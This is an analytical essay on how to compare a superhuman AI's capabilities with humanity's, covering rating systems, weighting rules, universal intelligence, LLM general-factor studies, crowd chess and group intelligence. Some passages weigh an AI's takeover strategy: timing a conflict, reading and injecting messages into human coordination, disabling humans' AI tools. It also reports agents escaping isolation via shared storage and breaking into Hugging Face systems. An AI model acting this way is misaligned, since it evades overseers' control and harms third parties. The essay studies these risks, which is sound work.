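In Yudkowsky's 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player, Mr. Humman, thinks he has a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi. Another character, Tessa, points out that this would require a rating of 2330 against Assi's 2400, and Humman is nowhere near 2330. Humman replies with a chess version of Kevin Kelly's objection, that a number can't sum up a player. He says some people are better at forks and others at skewers or pawn structure, so nobody in what he calls the top tier is really better than anybody else there.

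Tessa answers that Elo ratings don't depend on each player having a little engine of pure skill in their head. They only require results to be mostly transitive, which happens to be true of chess but might not have been. For every possible position, she imagines comparing the moves that two players would probably make and drawing an arrow to show who would choose better and by how much. About 90% of the arrows between Humman and the town's best player point the same way. The rating difference adds up the arrows, giving more weight to positions that are likely to arise when those two play.

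This is a good answer to Humman. Many separate skills can produce one useful number if most of the arrows agree and something determines how often each position comes up, as the rules and the players' habits do in chess.

Even in a board game, an opponent may be able to change those frequencies by steering the game towards unusual positions, roughly as the adversary that beat KataGo did. Suppose all the arrows are equally long and 10% of them favour the weaker player. Over 100 typical positions, the stronger player is better in 90 and worse in 10, a net lead of 80. If the weaker player could make the positions that favour it come up 60% of the time, that lead would become a deficit of 20.

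Outside board games, neither condition necessarily holds. Nothing determines how often a conflict would require persuasion or repairing power lines. In the parable, Assi concedes some of this, telling Humman that chess is a smaller universe than the Earth, one in which a player can be "just better", and that Humman must know many things that Assi doesn't.

When the conversation turns to AI, Tessa warns that any reasoning that proves a machine can't be smarter than a human will probably also prove that a human can't be smarter than a squirrel. Like the chimpanzee comparison, this counters the claim that no machine could be smarter than us, but it doesn't show how capable an AI would be. Tessa also asks why unarmed infantry don't charge at tanks, and Humman says that tanks are bad at driving themselves and at building more tanks. Those weaknesses wouldn't help infantry facing a tank, but they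 would matter more in a war lasting years, where somebody has to supply the fuel and replace the losses. How much an ability counts can therefore depend on how long the conflict lasts.

Yudkowsky ends the story by stipulating that tiny flying robots kill both characters. Some readers complained that Humman is a caricature of the other side. Another reader replied that Google DeepMind staff have seriously made one of Humman's arguments, that humans will always be worth trading with.

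### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose that tests measure three abilities on a scale from 0 to 10. The AI scores 9, 9 and 3, and humans score 6, 6 and 6. The comparison comes out differently depending on the rule:

| Rule | AI | Humans | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 9, 9, 3 | 6, 6, 6 | Neither |
| Average, equal weights | 7 | 6 | AI |
| Average, 60% on the third ability and 20% on each other | 5.4 | 6 | Humans |
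| Weakest link | 3 | 6 | Humans |
| Best single ability | 9 | 6 | AI |

Dominance requires the fewest assumptions, because nobody has to weigh one ability against another, but it almost never gives an answer. The longer or more detailed the list of abilities, the more likely each side is to be ahead somewhere, and a critic can always add one more task. This happens even between AI models. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads outright on 11, but Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max, which is weaker overall, leads outright on five others.

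In a weighted average, a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. If the third ability has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, the AI's average is $9(1-w)+3w$, or $9-6w$. Humans average 6 whatever the weights. The AI is therefore ahead if $w$ is below one half and behind if it is above. Two people who agree on every test score can still disagree about who is ahead if they choose different weights.

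An average also treats the size of the differences between scores as meaningful, which a test may not justify. If the third scale records only order, someone could relabel the human score of 6 as a 10 and leave the AI's at 3. The order stays the same, but the human average rises to 7.3 and passes the AI's 7. Only dominance comparisons are unaffected by such relabelling.

The weakest-link rule suits a plan in which every step must succeed, and the best-ability rule suits a conflict that can be won in any of several ways. Suppose the AI's scores translate into success chances of 90%, 90% and 30% on three independent tasks. If it must succeed at all three, its chance is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3$, or about 24%. If one success is enough, its chance is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.7$, or 99.3%. People who picture an AI having to secure chips, power and factories in turn are assuming the first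 calculation, while those who picture it looking for one fatal weakness are assuming the second.

Real conflicts mix these structures, and one ability can sometimes substitute for another. An AI that handled objects badly might pay or persuade people to do the work. Its score of 3 would then matter little, but it would matter a great deal if the work had to stay secret or people stopped cooperating.

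### Who chooses the weights

Companies choose weights whenever they define their goal. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) compare several such definitions in *Pathways to AGI*, including OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks". They argue that the wording influences which capabilities get attention and what outsiders measure. They also mention a leaked agreement under which OpenAI's technology would count as AGI once it had generated $100 billion in profit. These definitions may serve their purposes, but wages and profits reflect what customers pay for, so they give little weight to an ability such as sabotaging a power grid, which has almost no market price but could be decisive in a war.

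In a conflict, the contestants have some control over the weights. If each field of contest tested one ability, the AI would choose to fight where it leads 9 to 6, and humans would choose to fight where they lead 6 to 3. When neither side has full control, $w$ can stand for the share of the conflict that takes place in the field where humans lead. In the example, humans need to keep $w$ above one half to lead overall.

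Choosing the conditions of a conflict is therefore also an ability, and it may matter more than the three in the table. Which side gets to choose depends partly on who acts first. An AI that could decide when to start a conflict might wait until its weakness had gone or no longer affected its plan. Humans might have the choice instead if they noticed the danger early and could still switch off data centres. Testing the abilities separately would reveal little about which side would have this choice or how it would use it.

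### A weighting that covers every possible task

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, tried to avoid choosing weights by hand. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define a machine's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
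- $\mu$ is one environment, a process that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could run.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
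- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another has about a millionth of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of plain text. A realistic war would take far more to describe, so an agent's performance in one would hardly affect its score.

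A more fundamental objection is that $K$, the length of the shortest program, depends on the language the program is written in. Formally, it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose agent A gets full reward in one environment and none in a second, and agent B does the reverse. If the reference machine needs 2 bits for the first environment and 4 for the second, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and A's score is four times B's. On another machine the lengths could be swapped, and B's score would be four times A's. The formula gives no reason to prefer either machine.

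Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, though they found that natural choices barely changed the order of some simple agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that draws random programs from a very simple machine. Agents the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and the results stayed broadly the same after minor changes to the machine. This is modest evidence that the choice of machine matters little, since they tried only one basic machine.

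Theorists have found no general guarantee that the choice of machine has only a limited effect. Changing the machine alters every $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which adds at most a fixed number of errors when predicting a sequence. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, has no such guarantee, because a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences for an agent that acts. Requiring a "natural" machine, one that some reference machine can simulate with a short program, only moves the choice to the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, likewise treat the score as relative to a fixed machine.

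The formula still helps show that general ability can be a matter of degree. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it in *From AGI to ASI* to picture a continuum from human-level AI to the theoretical limit, though they say they don't mean it literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. That would bring the measure closer to a real conflict, but someone would again have to decide which tasks to include and how to weight them. The score is also an average over environments, so even exact scores for two agents would not give the odds of one beating the other.

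### Do AI abilities rise together?

The choice of weights matters less if the abilities are closely related. If a model that did better on one test always did better on all the others, any set of positive weights would put the models in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale discards a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak.

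Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together. Researchers usually find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and report its share of the total. In people this general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Several groups have since applied similar methods to language models, treating each model as a person taking the tests:

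| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, models from September 2024 on | 4 | 4 | 64% |

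The methods differ, and the share depends on the number of tests. Four completely unrelated tests would still give 25%. But all the analyses point to a strong common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation between tests of 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac's data and 0.56 for an earlier analysis of 29 models.

Part of the pattern comes from progress over time. Later models do better than early ones at everything, which makes any two tests look related. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score expected for each model's release date. The average correlation among the five tests was then 0.71, so models that are good for their date on one test tend to be good for their date on the others. If every pair of tests correlated at exactly 0.71, a general factor would explain $(1 + 4 \times 0.71)/5$, or 77%, of the variance, which is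 the share Krakauer found.

Krakauer also found signs of specialisation. With the general factor removed, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still correlated, as were scores in school arithmetic and programming, but models relatively strong in one pair tended to be relatively weak in the other. The drop to 64% coincides with the first models trained to reason at length, but it rests on four models, all now old, so it is only a hint that the factor may be weakening.

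The common factor may also come partly from how people build and test models. Krakauer notes that the models learn from overlapping data and that laboratories train with known tests in mind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) cites its 75% figure in warning that many popular tests measure the same thing. Capability indices, which give each model one score from many such tests, have the same limitation.

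A bigger problem for a comparison with humans is that a strong general factor among AI models shows that they share a profile, but not that the profile is level relative to people. Suppose that three successive models score 3, 3, 1, then 6, 6, 2, then 9, 9, 3 on the abilities in the earlier example. All the correlations are perfect and one factor explains 100% of the variation, so a single number ranks the models without any loss. But the best model is still behind humans on the third ability, so whether it is ahead of them overall still depends on the weights.

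### Where current profiles are uneven

Models seem to share weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that call for intuitive visual reasoning and sorted 8,573 failures by cause. Misperception accounted for 53%, failure to infer something not directly visible for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* likewise found, before GPT-6 Astra was added, that 16% of its items were missed by all eight models tested on all three tries.

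In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for the weakest abilities in the profile. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

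These models date from a period when AI made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few people who could contribute to that work would miscount mugs. The models' abilities are therefore uneven by human standards, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict, although the weakest ones are not very weak.

The exam can't show how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues chose its questions to expose weaknesses. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary reader. The Go researchers likewise trained their adversary to find weaknesses. A random sample of easy questions would presumably produce fewer errors.

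Small error rates could still matter in a long plan. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step plan would succeed only 54% of the time. An AI that noticed its errors and tried again would do much better, and the five best models got every family right at least once when allowed four tries. But retrying helps only if the AI can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and retrying can't undo a mistake that reveals the plan.

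Developers also work on weaknesses once they know about them. Kelly and colleagues selected their starting questions in May and June 2026 by testing them on the models of the time, and by November the best models answered nearly all of the finished set. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better than AI at some things for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. That may well be true, but current tests can't show which things those are, or whether a superhuman AI would need to be good at them to win.

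## Deciding who or what counts as humanity

The worked examples so far gave humans a score of 6 on every ability without saying which humans. An ordinary person, a specialist, a company and a whole civilisation would score very differently, and an AI could be far ahead of some of them and behind others. In chess, Stockfish's lead depends on who plays for humanity:

| Who plays for humanity | Approximate rating | Stockfish's lead at 3700 |
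|---|---|---|
| Median US tournament player | 1050 | 2,650 |
| Thousands of online voters | 2650 | 1,050 |
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak | 2882 | 818 |
| Anyone who may copy Stockfish's moves | 3700 | 0 |

A commenter under Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World* put the US median rating at 1000 to 1100. Rensch, in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, estimated that the voters on Chess.com played at a level above 2650. These ratings come from different pools, so the leads are only rough. Even so, the gap ranges from enormous to zero, and it disappears in the last row even though nobody got better at chess.

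### A scale for everyone alive

People who test AI models often compare them with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online workers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population instead. They set the difficulty of a question by the share $p$ of all living people who would answer it correctly:

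$$L = -\log_B p$$

If the base $B$ is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI that reliably answers level-3 questions does something very few people can do, whatever test the questions came from.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore took questions with known results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would have done on them. They gave each model the question, the success rate of the people who had answered it, and descriptions of those people and of the world's population.

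To check the method, the researchers gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as one age group or country, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while using the subgroup's own results would have been off by about 7 points. On TIMSS, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Predicting the whole world's results from one sample is also a larger extrapolation than predicting a sample's results from part of it, and there are no true results to check it against.

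Romero and colleagues also found that moving up one level made success much rarer for some abilities than for others. On the existing scales they started from, each level was supposed to make success ten times rarer. A level made it about 32 times rarer for "volume", roughly the amount of material to work through, but only about 5 times rarer for knowledge. Three levels up, success was some 33,000 times rarer for volume and 130 times rarer for knowledge. Someone who compared an AI's raw levels across abilities would therefore badly misjudge where it was most unusual. For social cognition, questions rated as harder turned out to be easier, probably because the researchers had too few difficult ones.

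The scale has a ceiling even if all the estimates are right. There are about eight billion people, so a task that only one of them could do would be at level 9.9 in base 10. A task that no individual can do alone, such as building an airliner, has no level, although companies build airliners. The scale could show whether an AI had overtaken every individual, but not whether it had overtaken a company or a government.

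### Champions against crowds

Several strong chess players have each played a game against an online crowd that chose its moves by vote. These are among the few contests in which a very large group faced one much stronger opponent:

| Player | Crowd | Conditions for the crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Karpov, 1996 | About 250 votes per move | Ten minutes per move | Karpov won in 32 moves |
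| Garry Kasparov, 1999 | Over 58,000 voters | Four coaches, 24 hours per vote | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | 68,969 players | Four coaches | Anand won in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen, 2025 | About 143,000 players | Five coaches, 24 hours per move | Draw in 32 moves |
| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 players | Two coaches | Rozman won in 41 moves |

The largest crowd lost to Rozman, the weakest of the five opponents. He is an International Master, one title below grandmaster, while the other four have all been world champions. The size of a crowd evidently matters less than how it picks its moves.

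Voting removes random mistakes more easily than mistakes that many people find tempting. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If half the voters choose at random, each move gets less than 2% of the vote from them, and the favourite of the better-informed half wins easily. But on the fifth move against Carlsen, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it failed by only 700 votes (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Rozman's opponents made several mistakes of this kind. Their coach, Dane Mattson, said the discussion could not overcome the majority's "capturing fever" (quoted by TarjeiJS in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*).

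Good moves can also lose because they split the vote. A humorous column in The Independent suggested that in Karpov's game the strong players divided their votes between two good moves, while the weaker players agreed on a duller one, which won. The crowd had little chance to coordinate, since the whole game took four and a half hours, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996).

### What organisation did for the 1999 team

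Kasparov said he put more effort into his game against the crowd than into any other of his career. Microsoft hosted the game and gave the voters a discussion forum and four teenage coaches, each of whom recommended a move. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that about 5,000 people voted on each move and that 90% to 95% of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. Between 10 and 20 people became regular analysts on the forum, and Marko, a volunteer, collected its most useful contributions so that others could find them.

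Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the analysts to the voters. She kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, replies, and the best arguments for and against each line. People could see which lines others had already refuted, so they didn't repeat the work, and voters got a detailed case for the move she recommended. Grandmasters stronger than Krush, including Alexander Khalifman of a chess school in St Petersburg, began sending her ideas. On move 10 she proposed a move that nobody had tried before, and Kasparov called it a great move. The voters then followed her recommendation on every move up to the fiftieth.

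Volunteers also shared databases of solved endings and ran chess programs on the positions. When it seemed both sides might end up with two queens, the team asked for and got a complete computer analysis of that ending.

Nielsen concludes that the team was stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. The commenter who supplied the US median disagrees about why the team played so well. Kasparov was rated only about 150 points above Khalifman, so Elo's formula would give Khalifman 30% of the points in ordinary games. The slow pace also took away much of Kasparov's advantage, since anyone could look up openings and move pieces around on a board instead of calculating in their head. The commenter would bet on three grandmasters rated 2500 against Kasparov if they could analyse together for a day per move. Nielsen replies that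 Krush had drawn useful ideas from many people. If the commenter is right, a team like this needs only a few experts and a crowd willing to follow them, though the Rozman game suggests that a crowd may not be willing.

The team's organisation failed in the endgame. On move 51 the voters narrowly preferred an inferior move to the one the forum had chosen. On move 58 an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation, and the crowd played a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. But Marko and Haworth judge that the game was already lost in theory after move 54, when the team made a pawn advance that Krush and the forum supported. Another coach had recommended a move that would have held the draw. Relying on one coordinator had helped the team for 40 moves, but here it led the team to adopt her mistake.

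Kasparov also had the advantage that the team planned in public, and he read its forum during the game. Martin Sims, a participant, showed that one person could cast 5% of the votes on a move. A superhuman AI might similarly be able to read much of what people wrote to one another while organising against it, and to add messages of its own.

### What single games cannot show

Carlsen's draw is weak evidence of how strong his opponents were. A crowd 200 rating points weaker than him would score 24% of the available points on average, which it could do by drawing 40% of its games and winning 4%. A draw would then be an ordinary result for that crowd, as it would be for one exactly as strong as Carlsen.

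Other results don't settle the question. Carlsen drew with an online crowd when he was 11 and drew again as the world's top-ranked player. Green reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that Anand beat his 2024 opponents in 24 moves. But Anand had only drawn with a crowd of over 5,000 while he was world champion, in a game he played at the same time as 19 others. Similar teams beat the grandmasters Varuzhan Akobian in 2012 and Arkadij Naiditsch in 2014, according to *The World*, a page on the site Chessgames.

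The conditions also changed from game to game. Carlsen played Chess960, where the shuffled starting position makes prepared openings nearly useless. By 2025 anybody with a phone could use an engine stronger than Carlsen, so the result could depend partly on how many voters secretly used one. After the draw with Carlsen, Craig Clawitter, a US national master who had voted in the game, told Michigan Public that the crowd might start winning soon (*Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*). Later that year a larger crowd lost to Rozman.

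### Experiments on small groups

Psychologists have tested groups under more controlled conditions. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five to see whether groups that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, as individuals do. In one experiment, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and for 44% in a second experiment with 152 groups.

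This collective intelligence factor also predicted how well a group would do on another task, such as playing draughts against a computer. It was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence among the group's members. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes and no one dominated the conversation.

Other researchers disputed both findings. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three experiments with 312 people and found that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking had no detectable effect. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the evidence for one general factor was weak. They pointed out that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce much of the same pattern. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), a team that included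 Woolley, then pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and also found that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did.

It is therefore unclear how much a small group gains from working well together and how much from having clever members. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for a middle position, that social skills predict a group's performance about as well as measured intelligence does. None of this research shows what happens when a group grows from five people to five million, and humanity's strength relative to an AI depends heavily on that.

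### Whether large groups add up

Someone who expects a superhuman AI to win easily can accept that groups outperform individuals and still argue that a huge group isn't equivalent to a much smarter mind. If a problem needs one difficult insight, a group may be only about as good as its best member. If ability is normally distributed, the best of a thousand people will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million will be 4.9, so making the group a thousand times larger improves its best member by less than two standard deviations.

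Large groups also spend much of their effort on coordination. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate this with a model of a firm. If $m$ people work together, the output per person is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

- $L$ is competence, which measures how good the workers are at the tasks themselves.
- The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly and then levels off. $\phi$ sets its size and is 1.75 in the example.
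- $c$ is the workers' skill at coordinating. If it is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows.

For specialists with a $c$ of 0.75, output per person is highest in a firm of six. If their competence is 5, each person produces 13.8 units in a firm of six, 13.2 in a firm of twelve, and 5.1 in a firm of a thousand. Imas and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so six is not an estimate of the best size for a real team. A thousand people still produce far more in total than six do, and they could avoid most of the loss per person by working in separate small firms. This works for selling software but may not work for fighting a war that needs one plan.

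The same model contains a reply based on the division of labour. Suppose that coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which gives the weaker skill more weight. A firm of coders has a competence of $2/(1/9+1/1) = 1.8$, whatever its size. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would be better than any of these people alone but worse than the mixed team. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence.

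A group can also draw on people who are not present. Humans today can do far more than humans ten thousand years ago, mostly because each generation inherits tools, writing and institutions and adds to them. Even the 1999 chess team started from published openings. Estimating humanity's strength from how well people solve new problems in a laboratory leaves out most of this cumulative culture.

This reply is a strong argument against the claim that groups never become much more capable than individuals, but a weaker reason for humanity to expect to win, because an AI trained on human writing inherits much of the same culture. Genewein and colleagues add that AI copies can directly pass on what they have learned, while people have to put it into speech or text. They think AI culture could eventually develop much faster than ours. Humans would still have the advantage of institutions that already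 work and knowledge nobody has written down, such as how to keep a particular factory running. How long that advantage would last depends on how quickly the AI could learn by doing or persuade people to help.

AI copies don't coordinate perfectly either. Imas and colleagues report that adding agents currently yields roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. Hundreds of them then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated on a large scale, but they based their plans on false beliefs about how their work would be graded. Like the chess crowds, they were vulnerable to mistakes that many members shared.

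### Definitions that compare an AI with a collective

Definitions of superintelligence differ in which humans the AI has to beat. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, define artificial general intelligence as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The AI must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less.

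A group of 20,000 experts would contribute 200,000 years of skilled work, which the AI would have to surpass within a year. The AI could use many copies of itself, since Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

The human standard is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. An AI that beat every organisation in one year might not beat organisations equipped with the following year's technology. The 2010 limit is also meant to rule out the extreme case, in which humans match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then asking it to do the task.

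Nobody could run this comparison as described, because experts today can't forget what they have learned since 2010. Someone could look instead at what research fields of that size achieved between 2010 and 2020, but those researchers weren't all working on one problem, their tools kept improving, and an AI trained on later text would already know their results. Current tests would also give little help with the organisational side. Barres and colleagues found that only 118 of 522 prominent AI benchmarks claimed to cover any of six features of work inside organisations, such as information spread among colleagues or decisions that need someone else's approval.

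Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI would count as superintelligent if it did about as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. This definition doesn't require choosing which year's technology the people have, because they may use everything available, including the AI itself. It is probably harder to satisfy, since people might still contribute something useful to a very capable system. Genewein and colleagues prefer their other definition, partly because readers could take "obsolescence" to mean that people no longer matter, although the AI would still need them to say which results are worth having.

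The obsolescence definition has a different drawback when applied to the capability gap. It compares the AI working alone with the AI and humans working together, but in a conflict they would be on opposite sides. Humans could be unable to contribute anything to an AI's research and still do the AI a great deal of harm by resisting it.

Imas and colleagues give a more mathematical definition. They represent each person as a list of scores, one for each ability, including skill at coordinating. The convex hull of these lists is the set of average scores possible for any mix of people. An AI is superintelligent if it dominates every average in the hull. In the example with coders and writers, it would have to beat the specialists' profiles of (9, 1) and (1, 9), the balanced team's (5, 5), and everything in between.

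Beating every mix of people is no harder than beating the best person at each ability, because an average can never exceed the highest score that went into it. An AI that scored 6 on both skills would have a higher competence than any human team in the example, whose best is 5. It still wouldn't be superintelligent by this definition, because the coders' 9 is higher than its 6. An AI that scored 10 on both would qualify only if it also coordinated better than the best human coordinator. In their worked example, Imas and colleagues also require the AI's $c$ to be above 1, so that output per copy keeps rising as more copies work together.

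The hull also contains averages rather than totals, so it is the same for a hundred people as for a billion with the same range of abilities. One copy of an AI that met all these conditions could still produce much less than a large company. Genewein and colleagues' definition depends on how much a group can achieve. It also allows a few weaknesses, because the AI has to win at virtually all tasks rather than every task. An AI could therefore meet either definition of superintelligence without meeting the other, even though Shane Legg co-wrote both.

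### Humanity with its own AI systems

In a conflict, humans would use whatever technology they had, including AI systems they still controlled, and not just the technology of 2010. Such tools can greatly change how strong the human side is. In Go, people learned the ring trick for beating KataGo from a program trained to find it, so the strongest human side was a small team with the right tool and time to use it.

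Whether AI tools should count in the human baseline depends on whether they would keep working. Suppose the superhuman AI scores 9 on some ability, unaided people score 6, and people using the previous generation of AI systems score 8. The gap is 1 with those systems, but it would grow to 3 if the superhuman AI could disable them or get them to act on its behalf. It could grow to 4 if long reliance on AI had lowered people's unaided score to 5. A test that let people use their tools would measure only the gap of 1.

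The collectives in these definitions are also better organised than real ones. Genewein and colleagues assume a well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity, but political divisions would keep humanity's actual strength well below that potential. At the start of a conflict, the human side might be only the staff of one company or the officials of one government who had noticed something was wrong. An AI weaker than humanity as a whole could therefore still be much stronger than the people who first had to stop it.

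## Measuring the AI side with current tests

Whichever people represent humanity in the comparison, the AI's figures have to come from tests that people can run now. Researchers turn test results into one number per AI model by collecting votes, rating models against test items, merging many tests into an index, timing people on the same tasks, or measuring how well a model predicts text. All these methods put successive models in a broadly sensible order. But their designers mostly wanted to compare AI models with one another, and the numbers reflect human ability only indirectly.

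### Ratings from votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that later became LMArena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which can also be used to rate chess players from their games. When one model leads another by 100 points, voters prefer its answers about 64% of the time.

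No human competes, so the ratings don't compare models with people. People take part only as judges, which limits the differences that votes can detect. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, independently of each other. Voters recognise correct answers, and choose at random when both models are right or both are wrong. Only A is right on 36% of questions and only B on 6%, so A gets 65% of the votes and a rating lead of about 108 points. If the questions were so hard that voters couldn't tell which answers were correct, the votes would split evenly and the lead would disappear, even with the models' accuracy unchanged.

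Very easy questions also split the vote evenly, because both models get them right. The rating gap therefore depends on what voters ask and how well they can judge the answers. Voters who can't check the content may also go by length, tone or formatting. If two models were both far more capable than their voters, the votes would measure preference rather than capability.

### Rating models against test items

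*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats test items as contestants, so it doesn't need voters. A model responds to an image, an exam question or a driving situation, and a scoring function converts its performance into a match score between 0 and 1. If the model does better than expected, its rating rises and the item's falls. A model loses more rating points for failing an easy item than for failing a hard one. Models never compete directly with each other, so the method compares them through their results on the items.

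The researchers tried this on six tasks. In one of them, motion planning, a program has to choose a car's path. The best AI planner had a rating of 2040.5 and the hardest driving situation had a rating of 2273.0. With a difference of 232.5 points, Elo's formula gives the planner an expected score of $1/(1+10^{232.5/400})$, or 0.21, on that situation. Sun and colleagues define a "competency gap" as the number of rating points a model would have to gain to reach a chosen expected score on the hardest item:

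| Expected score on the hardest situation | Rating needed | Gap from the best AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2273.0 | 232.5 |
| 90% | 2654.7 | 614.2 |
| 99% | 3071.3 | 1030.8 |

Only the first row comes directly from the data. For every task, the formula adds $400\log_{10}9$, or 382 points, to the first row to get the second, and $400\log_{10}99$, or 798 points, to the first row to get the third. No planner came close to a rating of 3071, so nobody knows whether the formula still holds there.

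Motion planning was also the only one of the six tasks with a human contestant, an expert whom the chart of ratings lists ahead of every AI planner. One scale can therefore hold a person, several AI models and a standard of near-perfection, which is more than chess ratings offer. But the standard is only as demanding as the hardest item in the test. If the researchers didn't assume a starting distribution, here with an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 350, an item that every contestant fails would have no finite rating, like an unbeaten chess player. Each task also has its own pool of contestants, so a rating of 2040 in driving can't be compared with a rating of 2040 in coding.

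### Capability indices

A capability index combines many tests into one score per model. The usual method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. For an index of AI models, the formula is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$.
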